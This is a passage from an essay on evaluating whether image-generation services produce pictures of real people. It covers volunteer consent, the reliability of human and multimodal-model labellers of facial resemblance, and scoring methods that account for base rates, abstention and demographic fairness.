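Researchers have mostly used public figures, without asking them. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that the people in their NAMESAKES dataset did not explicitly consent. They rely on the subjects' public status and on openly licensed photographs, and promise to remove anyone who objects. This is defensible for ordinary portraits of celebrities, but it would not justify using a private citizen, who is unlikely to learn of the dataset and so unlikely to get the chance to object.

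Lermen and colleagues avoided truly pseudonymous forum accounts for ethical reasons, which probably made their success rate too high. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to such accounts, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about a more careful person. Testing the procedure on volunteers would introduce the same bias, and by the same argument the measured rate of false alarms should carry over better than the rate of misses.

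The volunteers should agree separately to the use of their photographs, to the use of facts about their lives, and to friends seeing the results. They need a way to withdraw. If a volunteer withdraws, the tester should delete their face embeddings as well as their photographs.

Testers don't need to produce sexual pictures of the volunteers. The first three steps use only the request, so a tester can check whether the service would stop a request before generating a picture. For the fourth step, the tester can measure face matching on harmless portraits and apply the 2% threshold to the scores. This would not measure how well a recogniser works on sexual images, where the angle or lighting may differ, but no volunteer should have to accept such pictures so that testers can measure it.

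### Who can say whether two faces match?

Software alone cannot supply the resemblance labels, because different recognisers produced very different results for the same faces in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*. People have to check the labels, and the results depend greatly on who checks them.

In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) gave 20 British students a shuffled pack of 40 photographs and asked them to make a separate pile for each person. The pack contained 20 photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities, but the students did not know either woman or how many people to expect. The median student made 7.5 piles, and nobody sorted the photographs correctly. Almost all of the 20 Dutch volunteers who knew the celebrities made two perfect piles when given the same task.

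The students rarely put pictures of the two women in the same pile. Instead, they mistook different pictures of one woman for different people. If strangers like these students label the images in a test, they will often reject a true likeness, and the test will count a depiction of a real person as an invented face. The labellers should therefore be friends, relatives or colleagues of the person depicted. They are also the people whose recognition matters in a defamation case.

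Labellers who know the person depicted have their own bias. In another experiment, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to rate 480 photographs of 40 celebrities for likeness, from 1 to 7. Celebrities known to more of the students received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.95, even though students rated only the celebrities they knew. The researchers attribute this to people accepting a wider range of pictures as a face becomes more familiar. A volunteer's sister may accept a portrait that his new colleague rejects, so a test should record how well each labeller knows him.

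Even people who know a face very well can mistake a look-alike for the real person. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* reports a look-alike test in which students were right only 73% of the time about faces they knew very well, while police officers with exceptional face recognition ability were right 93% of the time. For faces they knew less well, students scored 67% and the officers 80%. A tester could reserve people with this ability for the look-alike items, which are the hardest.

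A face can be recognizable even in a poor image. *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections* used tiny images of bystanders taken from the reflections in a photographed person's eyes. People who knew the bystanders matched the faces correctly 84% of the time, and strangers did so 71% of the time. A small or blurred face in the background of a generated picture can therefore still identify a real person, so the test should include pictures with such faces.

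Matching the labellers' ethnicity to the subjects' is worthwhile, because people are worse at recognising faces of races other than their own. But in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, familiarity affected recognition at least ten times as much as race did, and at least thirty times as much when participants had to recognise a face from a new picture. If a tester has to choose, a friend of the subject is a better labeller than a stranger, even if only the stranger shares the subject's race.

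Some volunteers will not have enough friends willing to help. Strangers can learn a face to some extent, as Andrews and Burton (2013) found with a similar sorting task in *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*. Participants who knew that the pack showed only two people did better on a later matching test than those who did not. A tester could likewise start by showing strangers many varied photographs labelled with the volunteer's name. The tester could also choose strangers who are good at sorting photographs, since *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* found that such people tend to do well on other face tests.

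The photographs should include informal ones. In Jenkins and colleagues' ratings, pictures that met passport rules averaged 3.92 for likeness, compared with 4.23 for those that broke them, and open-mouthed smiles scored highest.

Labellers should not have to decide whether a picture is generated. In Kramer and colleagues' experiment, viewers who knew a celebrity's face best correctly accepted 79% of the real photographs but recognised only 29% of the generated pictures as generated. For viewers who knew the face least, the figures were 59% and 34%. Knowing a face helps a viewer identify the person in a picture, but if anything it makes a good fake more convincing.

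### Multimodal models as judges

A developer who wants to test every new version may want to replace the labellers with a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images. The published evidence on faces concerns mostly small open models. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether such models could tell if two photographs were of the same person. The best model averaged 81.1% over six collections of photographs, where guessing would give 50%, while a dedicated face recogniser averaged 97.3%. When the photographs were taken 30 years apart, the model scored 66.0% and the face recogniser 98.3%. The collections' licences did not allow testing of commercial models, so the best current models may do considerably better.

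Using more photographs of each person makes matching more accurate. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) had nine open models score pairs of pictures from 0 to 100, then averaged the scores over all available pairs. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, the best model's error rate was 5.1% on a collection with about 20 images in each set and 29.5% on one with fewer than four. The paper attributes much of the gap to the number of images. One of the nine models gave only two distinct scores, so it is useless for a procedure with thresholds at 2% and 50%.

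Newer commercial models agree with people fairly well on related tasks. For *MDMR-Bench* (2026), five people and several models judged whether generated pictures followed their instructions and reference images. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each agreed with the human majority about 85% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

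Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.64, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The questions covered much more than identity, so the model's agreement on faces alone could be higher or lower.

Two judges can also reach similar totals while disagreeing on individual cases. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) tested a way of preventing image models from copying someone's face. People favoured it over competing methods in 92% of their responses, and a GPT model did so in 94% of its comparisons. If both judged the same cases once each, they could have disagreed on as many as 14% of them. A tester should compare the human and model labels case by case.

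The context of a photograph can mislead even large models about who is in it. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mandela-Bench*, replaced a public figure's face in famous photographs with a synthetic one and asked 36 models who was in the picture. The worst-performing model named the original person in 72.7% of its answers, and Kimi K3 did so in 62.1%. Some models could tell the difference when shown the face alone. Kimi K3 distinguished the new face from the original in 55 of 119 cases, but it still judged the whole photograph authentic in 63.6% of those 55 cases.

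Naming the missing person was a mistake for the question that Bao and colleagues asked. But a viewer could reasonably take their example, a photograph of John F. Kennedy with a stranger's face, to be about Kennedy. The picture refers to him without resembling him. A model that judges resemblance should therefore see only the cropped face, while a model that judges reference also needs the prompt and the setting.

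Models' confidence needs checking as well as their answers. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the models have not overtaken people in calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. That study tested whether models could tell that a portrait was generated, not whom it showed, but calibration matters here too because the cost rule depends heavily on it. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 outputs a 2% chance of depicting a real person, about 20 should do so. Chance variation could put the count anywhere from about 11 to 29, so checking a threshold this low takes thousands of labelled outputs.

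For now, the safest arrangement is for people who know the volunteers to label a sample, and for a model to label the rest only after its labels have agreed with theirs on each type of item.

### Scoring the answers

A test with equal numbers of real and invented people makes software look much better than it will be in service. Suppose a checker has 95% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 95% specificity, meaning that it passes 95% of outputs that do not depict a real person. If 2% of 10,000 outputs depict a real person, there are 200 true cases and 9,800 others. The checker flags 190 of the first and 490 of the second, so

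share of flags that are right = 190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 28%

The share depends heavily on how rare the true cases are:

| Outputs that depict a real person | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A flagged image has a 28% chance of depicting a real person. That is far above the threshold for sexual images, so the service should block them, but below the 50% threshold for harmless portraits, so the service should release those. About one in 1,000 unflagged images depicts a real person, which is low enough to release both kinds. Even this checker is therefore useful, as long as developers don't assume that every flagged image depicts a real person.

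With sensitivity unchanged, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.9% for half of the flags to be right, and to about 0.2% for 90% of them to be right. Measuring a rate that low requires testing the checker on many invented people. If it makes no false alarms on 1,500 of them, its rate is probably below 0.2%, but the test could not show that the rate is much lower than that.

The test should also give credit for abstaining. NameRank gives 0 both to a model that answers "unknown" and to one that invents a biography, which suits its purpose of measuring recognition but gives a model no reason to admit ignorance. A better score for judging identity would add 1 for a correct answer, subtract *k* for a wrong one and leave the total unchanged for an abstention. A model then gains on average from answering only if its chance of being right is above

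k / (1 + k)

Lermen and colleagues' agent gave 226 right and 25 wrong answers about Hacker News users. If each wrong answer loses *k* points, the agent scores 201 with *k* = 1. With *k* = 9, where answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence, it scores 1, and a program that never answers would score 0. The penalty should reflect the harm a wrong name would do. *k* = 1 may be enough for a test of celebrity portraits, but wrongly naming a private man as the thief in a story is much worse and calls for a higher *k*.

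Since software could avoid all penalties by abstaining every time, the results should also include the share of cases it answered. A live service cannot simply abstain, because a user is waiting, so it has to ask the user a question, change the output or pass the case to a human reviewer. Testers should count the drawbacks of whichever it does.

Finally, the results should give misses and false alarms for each demographic group at the same threshold, because a single fairness score can be misleading. Öztürk and colleagues found this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same false match rate. On one collection, a model that performed badly for every group, with an overall error rate of 33.7%, scored 0.059. The best model had an error rate of 5.1% but scored 0.092, which makes it look less fair.

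On the same collection, white people had the highest error rate for five of the eight usable models, whereas dedicated face recognisers tend to do worst with darker-skinned people. The groups with the most errors also varied between collections and models, so a developer cannot apply one model's corrections to another.

Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. If a checker makes 5 mistakes on 100 people from one group, its true error rate for that group could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Few of the people in NAMESAKES are black, so a test that sampled it in the same proportions could miss even a large difference. Recruiting equal numbers from each group solves this, and the tester can weight the results afterwards to match the service's users.
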